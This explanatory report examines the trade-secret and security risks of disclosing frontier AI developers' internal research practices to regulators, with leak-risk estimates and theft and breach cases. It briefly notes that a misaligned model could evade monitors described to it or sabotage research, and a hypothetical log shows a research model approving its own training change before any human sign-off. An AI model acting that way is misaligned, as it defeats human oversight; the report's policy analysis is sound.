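# Trade secrets and security risks of disclosing internal AI research practices to regulators

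## What regulators want to see and what developers keep secret

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models among the most capable of their time. These companies now use their own models to help build the next ones by writing code, running experiments, producing training data and testing other models. In AI-automated AI research, AI systems propose, run or judge the work that produces new AI systems, with little human direction. The extreme form, in which each model builds a better successor without people, is called recursive self-improvement.

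Nobody claims that the extreme form exists yet, but the milder forms are well advanced. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models could complete software tasks in March 2024 that take a person about four minutes, and two years later they could complete tasks that take about 12 hours. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The Straits Times reported that finding in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. It also reported the view of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention but could do so in the near future. AI's role in building AI comes in degrees, so a rule that limits it has to draw a line somewhere. That line could depend on who chose the experiment,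 who checked the result, and how long the system ran before anybody looked.

The case for requiring disclosure rests on the harm a flawed model could do when deployed inside a developer. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that such a model could skew safety research, introduce weaknesses into code or poison the next model's training data.

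### Research that leaves no trace in the product

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can use it too. Some writers, including Kwon and Casper (2026) in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use the term only for models that nobody outside the company can use. Charnock and colleagues deliberately use the broader meaning, which suits this subject better because developers keep using a model to work on their training code after customers get access to it.

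A developer's own staff usually have access to a new model before anyone outside the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, puts this lead at weeks or months, and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The internal version may also be quite different from the released one. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to change experimental code and launch training runs.

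Very little of a company's internal AI research practices shows in the products it sells. A customer can measure how well a finished model writes code but cannot tell whether a person or an earlier model picked the training data, or whether anyone read the results of one experiment before the next began. Internal use also produces none of the user complaints, press coverage or attention from rivals that released products attract. Kwon and Casper see a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee companies, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. If a regulator looks only at released products, the detection probability (the chance that a given form of oversight finds a violation that has taken place) must be close to zero, unless an employee talks.

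Much existing law nonetheless focuses on AI products. The European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system is "placed on the market or put into service". But it also counts a company's "own use" as putting into service, so a model that does research for its developer may or may not be exempt. A code of practice under the Act narrows this gap for companies that sign it, by asking them to manage serious risks over a model's whole life. In the United States, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. The bill would let officials request code, training data and the model, but on Kwon and Casper's reading it has no means of enforcement against a system that stays in the developer's custody. California's and New York's laws do cover internal use, through reporting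 duties that a later section describes.

### What is only proposed

As of early December 2026, no US federal law bans AI-automated AI research, and the British government has announced no ban. The European and US state rules that Kwon and Casper surveyed in January 2026 impose duties to assess, document and report, but do not prohibit the research. Their survey does not cover China. Bans have been proposed, and the proposals differ considerably in what they would forbid.

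The most sweeping bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would stop all training and modification of models above a set amount of computing until a new federal department had written safety rules. It would also permanently ban AI that surpasses people in most fields and restrict systems that could help create it. The Senate and House versions went to committee in September. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January.

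Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act aims more directly at the research itself. It would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). According to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, it would also put independent auditors inside every frontier developer, have them report to a new agency, and make it a crime to disable logging or containment systems. Such auditors are one form of embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to some of its internal systems.

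*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, one of which would prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei rejects a ban and instead recommends slowing development with a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help to improve later ones. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a more modest proposal in Congress, would have the federal standards institute, NIST, track self-improvement, according to the Office of Congressman Whitesides.

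All of these depend on evidence from inside the company, and the waiting period is the clearest example. If a developer must wait until day fourteen before using a new model to work on its successor but starts on day three, the violation happens entirely within its own data centres. The successor may come out months later and look like any other model.

What, then, would a regulator ask for? Charnock and colleagues offer a list, and several of its questions go straight to the matter:

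- On which kinds of task do internal models work?
- Do they usually run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?
- How much of the computing that the company spends on running models internally goes to these ones?

A company could answer each of these questions in a sentence, but a regulator who doubts an answer has to examine the evidence for it, which contains the company's secrets.

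### Four kinds of inside information

Developers tend to speak of "sensitive information" as a single category. Separating it into types is useful because they differ in who would want them and how much a regulator needs them.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A competitor could study a stolen copy or use its output to train its own model, though it could hardly sell the copy openly. A foreign state would not face that constraint. It could run the model on its own machines, where an account ban would have no effect, and train it to stop refusing requests. A criminal could do the same on a smaller scale, and could also privately test ways to break the public version. Weights are probably the worst thing for a developer to lose, but regulators would learn little about internal research practices from them, because weights do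 not record decisions such as who approved a training run.

An algorithmic secret is unpublished know-how about building models, such as the architecture (the model's basic design), the training methods and the data recipes. A competitor gains the most from obtaining one, because it can skip the failed experiments and use the method in its next model, where outsiders will struggle to recognise it. A foreign state gains the same advantage for its developers, and a larger one if they are short of chips, because a better method gets more out of each chip. An ordinary attacker can do little with a training recipe except sell it.

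Disclosing details of safeguards poses a greater security risk than commercial risk. These details cover the monitors that watch internal models, the filters that block dangerous requests, the controls on access and the results of attempts to defeat them. A competitor who copied a good safeguard would do the original developer modest harm and might benefit everybody else. A foreign intelligence service or a criminal could use the same information to find gaps in the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could use a description of its monitors to evade them. They also give an example of the value of outside access. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, with the company's cooperation, and found several new vulnerabilities. Attackers could use a report on such vulnerabilities until the company fixes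 them.

Regulators most need the records of how research is done and approved, such as experiment logs, review notes, allocations of computing, and lists of who or what may start a training run. A competitor would learn the developer's strategy from these records. Charnock and colleagues mention that it could find out in advance about a large new training run, or discover uses of AI in the research process that it had not thought of. They also worry that a developer may feel compelled to speed up its internal research if it learns that a rival has moved computing towards its own. A foreign state would learn which employees hold authority, and so whom to recruit or deceive, and an attacker would learn which accounts are worth stealing.

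Research records are awkward to disclose because they also contain information that developers keep secret. An experiment log describes the method under test, and an approval form may name the monitor running at the time.

### What makes something a trade secret

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. A developer who leaves a valuable recipe on an open web page has no trade secret, and neither does one who locks away a document that would be useless to anyone else.

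Trade secret protection needs no registration and lasts as long as the information stays secret, whereas a patent gives its holder an exclusive right for a limited time in exchange for publishing the invention. The law provides a remedy against people who steal a trade secret or break a promise to protect it, but generally not against a rival who works out the same method independently or infers it from a document the company released.

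Publishing a method destroys the trade secret, because the method is no longer secret and its value can no longer come from secrecy. A court cannot reverse this. Disclosure under a duty of confidence need not have the same effect. Companies routinely share trade secrets with employees, suppliers and lawyers without losing protection, because those people have a duty not to use the secrets or pass them on. Disclosure to a regulator can work the same way, provided that the duty binds its staff before they receive the documents. The duty lets the developer sue after a leak, but suing does little to help if a foreign laboratory already has the method.

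Not everything a developer wants to hide is a trade secret. Some details of safeguards have little commercial value but still deserve protection for security reasons. Other records are merely embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company that reports high autonomy and little human review may attract scrutiny, and that no form of confidential handling can remove the risk that regulators will dislike what they find. A developer may therefore mark a page secret to protect sensitive information or to avoid scrutiny, and outsiders cannot tell which.

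### Four audiences

"Disclosure" can mean four quite different things, depending on who receives the document.

Information released to the public, including journalists, researchers and customers, is available to everyone. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving this audience high-level summaries or briefly delaying publication. Redaction, which removes passages from a report before a wider audience sees it, also protects sensitive information.

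As a public body with legal powers, a regulator may be able to demand documents and punish false answers. It can also receive information that should not be made public. Maheshwari and colleagues, for example, intend their indicators of insider threat (the danger from a company's own staff) mainly for confidential submission to regulators.

A contracted reviewer is an outside specialist who sees material under an agreement with the developer. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models in this way, and Anthropic shared existing internal documents and answered written and spoken questions. Contracted reviewers often have technical skill that a new agency lacks, but they see only what the contract allows. Without a law behind them, they also depend on the developer's willingness to sign another contract.

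No rule is meant to inform competitors, but they read everything addressed to the public and understand it better than most of the public does. A single sentence may answer a question for a rival's engineers even if it means nothing to a legislator. Competitors may also hire people who used to work for the regulator or the reviewer. Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers can likely contain most of the risk by sending sensitive details to regulators and trusted reviewers through secure channels. That seems right for answers that fit in a sentence, but less obviously right for the raw records.

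### One log, two readers

In a hypothetical example, a rule requires a developer to have a named person approve in advance any change that an AI system proposes to a frontier model's training method. An inspector asks the developer for one night's log of training experiments.

| Time | Proposed by | Approved by | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14 | Research model | Research model | Remove repeated web pages after the first third of training | Same test score, 9% less computing |
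| 02:51 | Research model | Research model | As above, with more mathematics in the last tenth | Higher score, 14% less computing |
| 03:20 | Research model | Research model | Apply both to the new flagship model | Running |
| 09:30 | Research model | Head of training | Apply both to the new flagship model | Approved after start |

The time and approval columns show the inspector a violation. The research model changed the flagship model's training at 03:20 without prior approval, and a person signed off six hours later. A competitor could use the last two columns to learn the recipe, an estimate of how much it saves, and that a new flagship is in training.

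The developer might offer to black out those two columns. This would protect the recipe, but the inspector could no longer distinguish the 03:20 entry, which broke the rule, from the two small trials before it, which may not have.

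## What a stolen research secret is worth

The recipe in that log cut the computing needed to train a model by 14%. A competitor who read it would gain only a temporary advantage, because its own researchers are also improving their methods and would probably find something equally useful before long. The theft saves the competitor the time this would have taken, which a simple formula can roughly estimate.

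### From a saving to a lead

Suppose a leading developer halves the amount of computing it needs to train a model to a given standard. It can then build the same model at half the cost, or spend the same money on a better one. It benefits quickly because, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out, a developer can use a better training algorithm in its next training run. A follower without the method has to make up the difference with its own improvements.

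Let k be the factor by which the secret cuts the compute needed, so k = 2 for a halving. Let g be the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that each year developers need g times less compute to reach the same standard. After t years of ordinary progress the follower needs g^t times less compute than when it started. It draws level when g^t = k, which gives

t = ln k / ln g

with t in years and ln the natural logarithm. A follower that steals the secret skips those t years.

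| Saving from the secret | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% less compute (k ≈ 1.16) | 1.6 months | 1.0 month | 0.7 months |
| Half the compute (k = 2) | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 3.0 months |
| A tenth of the compute (k = 10) | 25 months | 15 months | 10 months |

Ten recipes that each save 14% would together be worth about 16 months at g = 3, provided they all work in combination. Leaking a single line of an experiment log may therefore give away only a few weeks' advantage, but leaking a year of logs could give away far more.

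The lead can also shrink while the secret is kept. At g = 3, a halving is worth 7.6 months on the day it is discovered. A thief who gets it six months later gains only 1.6 months if their own researchers have been finding equivalent methods in the meantime. If those researchers have been finding different methods, the thief can add the stolen one to them and still gain the full 7.6 months.

These estimates assume that the follower would otherwise catch up at rate g. A company with few experienced researchers may be slower, and everyone outside the leading companies will be slower if those companies stop publishing. In either case, the secret is worth more than the formula suggests. It is worth less to a follower that can buy more chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. A follower keeping up with that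 pace would make up a factor of two in about three months even at g = 3, but a state that cannot get enough chips could not do this.

### How uncertain the yearly gain is

The usual starting point for g is about 3, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which measured progress as the fall in model size and training data needed for the same performance. Its data ran from 2012 to 2023 and mostly concerned pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Amodei guessed about 4 in 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6.

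MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In its analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to match an existing capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 per year, counting improvements in the training that follows pre-training. This is the right quantity for a follower. But developers may have tuned later models to the tests, which would make them look more efficient than they are.

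*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10. The paper describes this method as quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that relaxing the statistical assumptions behind some published estimates could change them by nearly a factor of ten. If g, the yearly reduction factor, is between 2 and 60, halving compute is worth between two months and a year of progress.

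The value of k also depends on who is using the method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains are much larger at large scale. It estimates a total gain of roughly 3,360 times over about a decade at the compute levels of leading models in 2023, but the gain over ten years could be only 20 times for very small training runs. A small company that stole a leading developer's method might therefore gain little from it, while a rival with comparable data centres would get the full benefit.

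### Secrets that fit in a sentence

Some valuable methods can be described in one sentence. Developers once spent most of a growing training budget on making the model bigger. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a smaller model trained on more text does better for the same compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* credits this change with a 3.7-fold saving in compute, which at g = 3 would be worth 14 months. If DeepMind had kept the finding secret instead of publishing it, anyone who overheard it and already had a training team could have started using it the same week.

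Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million are a few lines of code.

Most know-how is harder to steal. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, argues that AI progress comes less from definable inventions than from better data, heavy spending on compute, management techniques and technical skill. Epoch AI likewise suggests that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. A thief who learns that a rival filters its data carefully still has to write the filters, run them and find out which ones help. That requires working code, enough compute for the experiments and staff who understand the problem, and a thief with all three may not be far behind to begin with.

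A written report can fully reveal a secret that fits in a sentence, but it can convey very little of a team's skill at running ten thousand chips without a breakdown. Raw records fall in between, since they may include code and settings that save a competent rival a lot of trial and error.

### Stealing the model or imitating it

A thief can use a stolen method in every model they train afterwards, whereas stolen model weights stay the same while the developer trains a successor. A group with plenty of chips but poor methods would probably gain more in the long run from stealing methods than weights, though one that wants to mount a cyberattack next month would want the weights.

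Weights are also the better protected of the two, or at least there is a clearer standard for protecting them. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research institute RAND set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), each defined by the attacker that a developer could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals making opportunistic attempts
- SL3: organised cybercriminals and insiders
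- SL4: the standard operations of leading state hacking organisations
- SL5: those organisations' top-priority operations

Many of the defences that protect model weights also help to protect research methods, but less well. A frontier model's weights make a very large file, so a developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold it and notice an unusual transfer. Those measures don't stop an employee from remembering a training recipe and leaving with it.

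A developer can imitate a model without a break-in through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the original's answers until it behaves similarly. Musser notes that this costs far less than building the original. Distillation works on any model that the imitator can query, so a confidential report to a regulator adds almost nothing to the risk. It doesn't work on models kept for internal use, and it copies behaviour without revealing how the developer produced it. Musser does describe one attack that modest disclosure could make easier, in which someone who knows how a developer collects its data plants manipulated material online for the developer to pick up.

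### Proven theft and alleged theft

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the indictment, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. At trial, prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages of material on Google's AI chips, the networking between them, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan, and circulated a document saying the company only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

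In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence of such intent or knowledge, and upheld the others (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding had applied to a Chinese government-backed talent programme, but only after the period of the theft. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison.

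Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). One of the five, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denies ever investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

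The case shows that one employee could copy confidential files from a leading AI company for almost a year. It is weaker evidence about training methods, because Ding mostly took the design of Google's computing infrastructure. The case also does not suggest a highly skilled operation. In an August ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

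Lawsuits between companies have established less. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that departing employees had taken confidential information. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had alleged no misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026). The amended complaint dealt more directly with research methods. It concerned a presentation that a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, and xAI claimed that OpenAI wanted his knowledge of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Lin permanently dismissed this version in June, according to CNA's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. xAI is suing Li separately,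 and he denies wrongdoing.

Apple and OpenAI accuse each other of theft in a dispute over consumer devices rather than AI research. Apple sued in July 2026 and OpenAI filed counterclaims on 27 November, according to Reuters' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. No court has ruled on who is right. More such suits seem likely because AI companies have few other legal ways to protect their technology, according to lawyers who spoke to Schliep (2026) for *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*.

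A criminal case from this autumn is more alarming, if the allegations are true. Federal prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology (Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). They persuaded a court to keep him in custody, arguing that he had considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia (Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*), though such ties do not show that he worked for its government.

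None of these cases has produced a standing verdict that a foreign state took a frontier developer's research methods, but Amodei said in the same March 2025 talk that he was sure people were trying to steal such secrets and that they might be succeeding. The lack of a verdict is little reassurance, because a competent intelligence service would avoid getting caught, and a government that did catch one might prefer not to say so. Without verdicts, though, estimates of how much states have already stolen are guesses.

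### The argument that ideas spread anyway

Some people doubt that secrecy achieves much, because ideas leave companies by many lawful routes. Engineers change jobs and take their experience with them. OpenAI says 400 people have joined it from Apple alone. In the xAI case, Lin held that asking candidates about their past work is routine, and that treating it as theft would expose any employer that asked to liability. Researchers at different companies also read the same papers and run into the same problems, so they often arrive at the same answers.

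*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Most of the rest came from a 2022 finding about model size and data. Neither method stayed secret for long, and Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. But leading companies now publish much less about their training methods, so a future discovery of that size might stay inside one company for some time.

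A more recent measure is how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind the state of the art. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (2025). Running the formula backwards from a three-month lag gives a factor of only 1.3 at g = 3, or 2 at g = 16. If that were the whole gap, everything the closed companies knew would amount to less than one large discovery, so no single secret could be worth very much to the best open-weight developers.

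The gap is probably wider than that. Epoch AI compared released models, which trail those developers use internally. Benchmarks may overstate the abilities of models trained with the tests in mind. Some followers may also have kept up by distilling the leaders' models or by theft, in which case a short lag would be a sign of leaks rather than a reason to stop worrying about them. Still, the diffusion argument makes it hard to believe that an ordinary training recipe stays valuable for years.

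The formula applies less well to the practices a company uses to automate its research, which are the ones a regulator would ask about. It treats a secret as a one-off saving, but a better way of using AI systems to run experiments would raise the follower's own rate of progress. Suppose the compute the follower needs for a given result falls by a factor of 3 each year, and a stolen practice raised that factor to 4. The follower would need 1.3 times less compute than it otherwise would have after one year, 1.8 times less after two, and 2.4 times less after three. This advantage would grow until the time when the follower would have worked out the practice for itself.

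## How disclosure adds to the risk of a leak

A developer can lose a secret without a regulator's involvement, as Google did when Ding copied its files. Showing the secret to a regulator adds another place from which it can leak. Only this added risk counts against disclosure, since the developer already faces the rest.

Suppose that a developer leaks a given secret with probability p in any one year. It then shares the secret with n new holders, such as a regulator, a contracted reviewer and a government laboratory, and each of them leaks independently with yearly probability q. The secret survives the year only if nobody leaks it, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q)^n. Without disclosure it survives with probability 1 − p. The difference is the added risk:

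added risk = (1 − p)(1 − (1 − q)^n)

With invented figures of p = 0.30, q = 0.02 and n = 3, the chance that at least one of the three new holders leaks is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. Multiplying this by 0.70, the chance of no leak without disclosure, gives about 4.1 percentage points, so the yearly chance of a leak rises from 30% to about 34%.

The formula multiplies by 1 − p because a leak from the regulator does new harm only in a year when the developer has kept the secret itself. A well-protected developer has more of those years, so it has more to lose:

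| Developer's own yearly risk (p) | Risk after disclosure | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.4% | 2.4 points |
| 30% | 34.1% | 4.1 points |
| 5% | 10.6% | 5.6 points |
| 1% | 6.8% | 5.8 points |

Disclosure barely changes the risk for a developer that already leaks in most years, but it makes a leak nearly seven times as likely for one whose risk would otherwise be 1%. A developer that resists disclosure on security grounds should therefore have to show how well it guards the secret now.

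The calculation also assumes that disclosure leaves p unchanged. Outside scrutiny might lower p, since METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems exposed weaknesses that the company could then fix. In the worked example, the added risk disappears if scrutiny lowers p from 30% to just under 26%. No one knows whether it would lower p that much.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula's most serious omission is that several developers may have their files in one archive. Suppose five developers each use a separate reviewer with a q of 2%. The chance that all five reviewers leak in the same year is about three in a billion. If the five developers instead file with one regulator that also has a q of 2%, and a single break-in opens the whole archive, the chance that all five developers' files leak is 2%. The formula doesn't capture this difference because it covers only each developer's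 own risk, which is the same in both cases.

A shared archive probably has a higher q as well, because it is worth more to a thief. The securities trade association SIFMA and three other financial industry groups described agency systems as "concentrated repositories" of sensitive information on many firms in a letter to the US Treasury secretary (SIFMA, 2025). The groups were lobbying for their members to keep such data on their own machines, but the point is still valid. An archive also lets a thief combine documents. *How to Keep Trade Secrets Secret When Regulators Expect AI Transparency* (Suarez and Haie, 2025) warns that several datasets may together expose a technology that none of them would expose alone.

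The assumption of independence can fail in either direction. An intruder who cannot get into a well-guarded developer may try the regulator next, so q may rise as p falls. Or one flaw in widely used software could let the same intruder into both, in which case the second theft would add little harm.

Finally, the formula treats every leak as the loss of the whole secret. A leak from a regulator that holds one night's experiment log would expose only that log, while a leak from the developer's servers could expose years of logs.

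### What intruders have taken from regulators

The damage from a leak at a regulator is easiest to measure in the 2016 intrusion into EDGAR, the system through which companies file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies could submit test filings to check that the system would accept the real ones, and some put their real, unpublished earnings in the tests. The SEC (2019) alleged that a Ukrainian hacker copied these files and passed them to traders, who traded before at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million.

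The US Department of Justice's *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme* describes an alleged theft in which a company uploaded a test filing at 3:32 one afternoon and thieves copied it six minutes later. By 3:59, an accomplice had bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares. The company published its results at 4:02, and the accomplice sold the shares over the next day for a profit of more than $270,000. Share trades leave records that investigators can follow, unlike the use of a stolen training method.

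Intruders at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) targeted files that companies had submitted to get COVID-19 vaccines approved. Mezher (2021) reported in *Cyberattack* that Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna had all acknowledged that the intruders accessed documents from their submissions. EMA said the breach was limited to one computer application, but some of the companies' documents later appeared online. The intruders also published internal emails about the evaluation of the vaccines, and EMA found that some of the emails had been altered in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. If intruders similarly published a doctored version of a frontier developer's safety report, the developer might have to publish the confidential original to refute it.

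The breach at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises large American banks, lasted much longer. Intruders had access to staff email from May 2023 to February 2025, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence, and SIFMA's letter gives the number of emails as about 148,000. The intruders got in through a service account with administrator privileges, and the OCC learned of the breach from Microsoft.

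The OCC (2025) reported "no indication of any impact to the financial sector" in its first public notice, on 26 February. Six weeks later it told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition, and its acting head spoke of "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". First statements about a breach therefore deserve some caution.

That breach also damaged supervision. JPMorgan and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). A source told Banking Dive that Citi saw no need to stop because it had not been emailing classified information. Companies may send a regulator less information after a leak, which lowers its chance of detecting the next violation. An AI regulator that relied on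 voluntary cooperation would be especially exposed to this.

An intruder can also break into a system without, as far as anyone can tell, taking any data. In January 2024 someone broke into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a US government system for plants that hold dangerous chemicals. The system contained the plants' chemical inventories, analyses of their weak points, security plans and personal details of people the government had checked for terrorist links. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that ran it, reports in its *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* that the intruder planted a program on a remote-access device and used it several times over two days. CISA found no evidence that any data left the system. The files were encrypted, and the intruder's type of access did not reach the keys. This is CISA's account of its own failure, but it describes specific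 defences that would have limited the damage.

Regulators have had further breaches in 2026:

- In June an attacker got into the systems of the NAIC, the standard-setting association of American insurance regulators, through a previously unknown flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft software, according to Poireault (2026), in *US Federal Insurance Regulator Confirms Data Breach Via Oracle Flaw*. Sellers (2026), in *Terabytes of data dumped on the dark web*, reports that terabytes of data followed. That figure alone does not establish how much of it insurers had supplied in confidence.
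- In October the European Commission detected an attack in which the intruders had used AI. It exposed the names and email addresses of people using the Commission's EU Academy website, according to Kovacs (2026), in *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*. A training site is a long way from a store of company secrets, though the Commission is also the body that will hold many AI developers' documents.
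- On 6 November the Philippine corporate regulator detected an incident that may have exposed personal profiles. Its initial finding is that no company records were affected, according to the Daily Tribune's *NPC weighs action over SEC data breach* (2026). Nine other Philippine agencies had also reported breaches of personal data.

### Mistakes and departures

An authority can leak a company's secrets without being hacked. Suarez and Haie, who advise companies on such matters, list human error and inadequate protection as causes alongside cyberattacks. An official can attach the wrong file to an email, or accidentally release a page containing a training recipe in response to a public records request. Redaction can also fail if someone draws a black box over the text in an electronic document without deleting the text itself.

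Poor internal rules make such mistakes more likely. After a 2023 breach at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, its inspector general found that the bureau lacked controls to limit access to confidential information about the firms it supervised. The bureau also had no defined process for telling a firm that its information had leaked, according to SIFMA's letter.

Officials also change jobs, and an AI regulator will want to hire the same people that frontier developers want. An official who leaves to work for a rival of the developer that disclosed a secret may reveal it unintentionally, because an engineer who knows that an approach worked elsewhere will find it hard to recommend a different one. Restrictions on later employment, discussed in a later section, can delay this.

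For leaks of this kind, the number of people who see a secret matters more than the number of organisations that hold it. Suppose each reader has a one in 1,000 chance per year of passing it on. An agency with 20 readers then has a q of about 2% from this cause alone, compared with about 0.5% for an agency with five. If all three holders in the earlier example cut their readers from 20 to five, and the secret could leak from them only through staff, the added risk would fall from 4.1 percentage points to about 1.0.

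### Why nobody can read q off the record

These cases show that regulators do lose companies' confidential information, including to capable attackers. They can't be used to estimate q, because every body on the list had a breach and the list alone would put q at 100%. A fair estimate would have to cover all the agencies that hold company secrets, including their years without a breach, which don't make the news.

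Some breaches are missing from these cases because nobody noticed them. The OCC's breach lasted 21 months and might have lasted longer if Microsoft had not been watching. American agencies must notify Congress of major incidents, so their failures are also better documented than those in countries with weaker disclosure rules. The cases do not show that regulators are worse than companies at keeping secrets, because that comparison would need the same count for companies.

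None of the stolen files described an AI developer's research methods. Foreign intelligence services would want those methods more than a bank's capital plan, and attackers can now use AI, so the risk of a leak may be higher than past rates indicate.

### Holding less, and holding it for less time

The surest way to lower q is for the regulator not to collect the secret at all. Some companies put invented earnings in their EDGAR test filings, so those filings contained nothing worth stealing. An AI regulator could ask what proportion of training changes a person approved in advance and check a sample of the entries, while the recipes stay with the company. Collecting less also has drawbacks. CISA never gathered contact details for the people it had vetted, so after the intrusion it had to ask the chemical plants to warn them.

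When inspectors need the sensitive material, they can read it on the company's premises without taking a copy. American bank regulators moved towards this approach after the OCC breach. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) lets a bank flag documents as highly sensitive, such as network diagrams or detailed results of test attacks on its systems. Examiners then discuss with the bank whether to read them on site, view them on its computers, or accept a redacted or summarised version. The agencies also promise to notify affected banks within 72 hours of establishing that a breach has probably occurred and whom it affects. The statement gives banks no enforceable rights, and examiners can still take a copy if they decide that the supervisory record needs one and their superiors approve.

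SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) describes ways to protect sensitive material, including AI models, data sources and validation records. A company can host the files in an application that records every view and blocks downloads, or show them in a screen-sharing session. It can limit access to named examiners who need the information. If a file must leave the company, SIFMA wants a written agreement beforehand on where the regulator will store it, who may open it, and when and how the regulator will destroy it.

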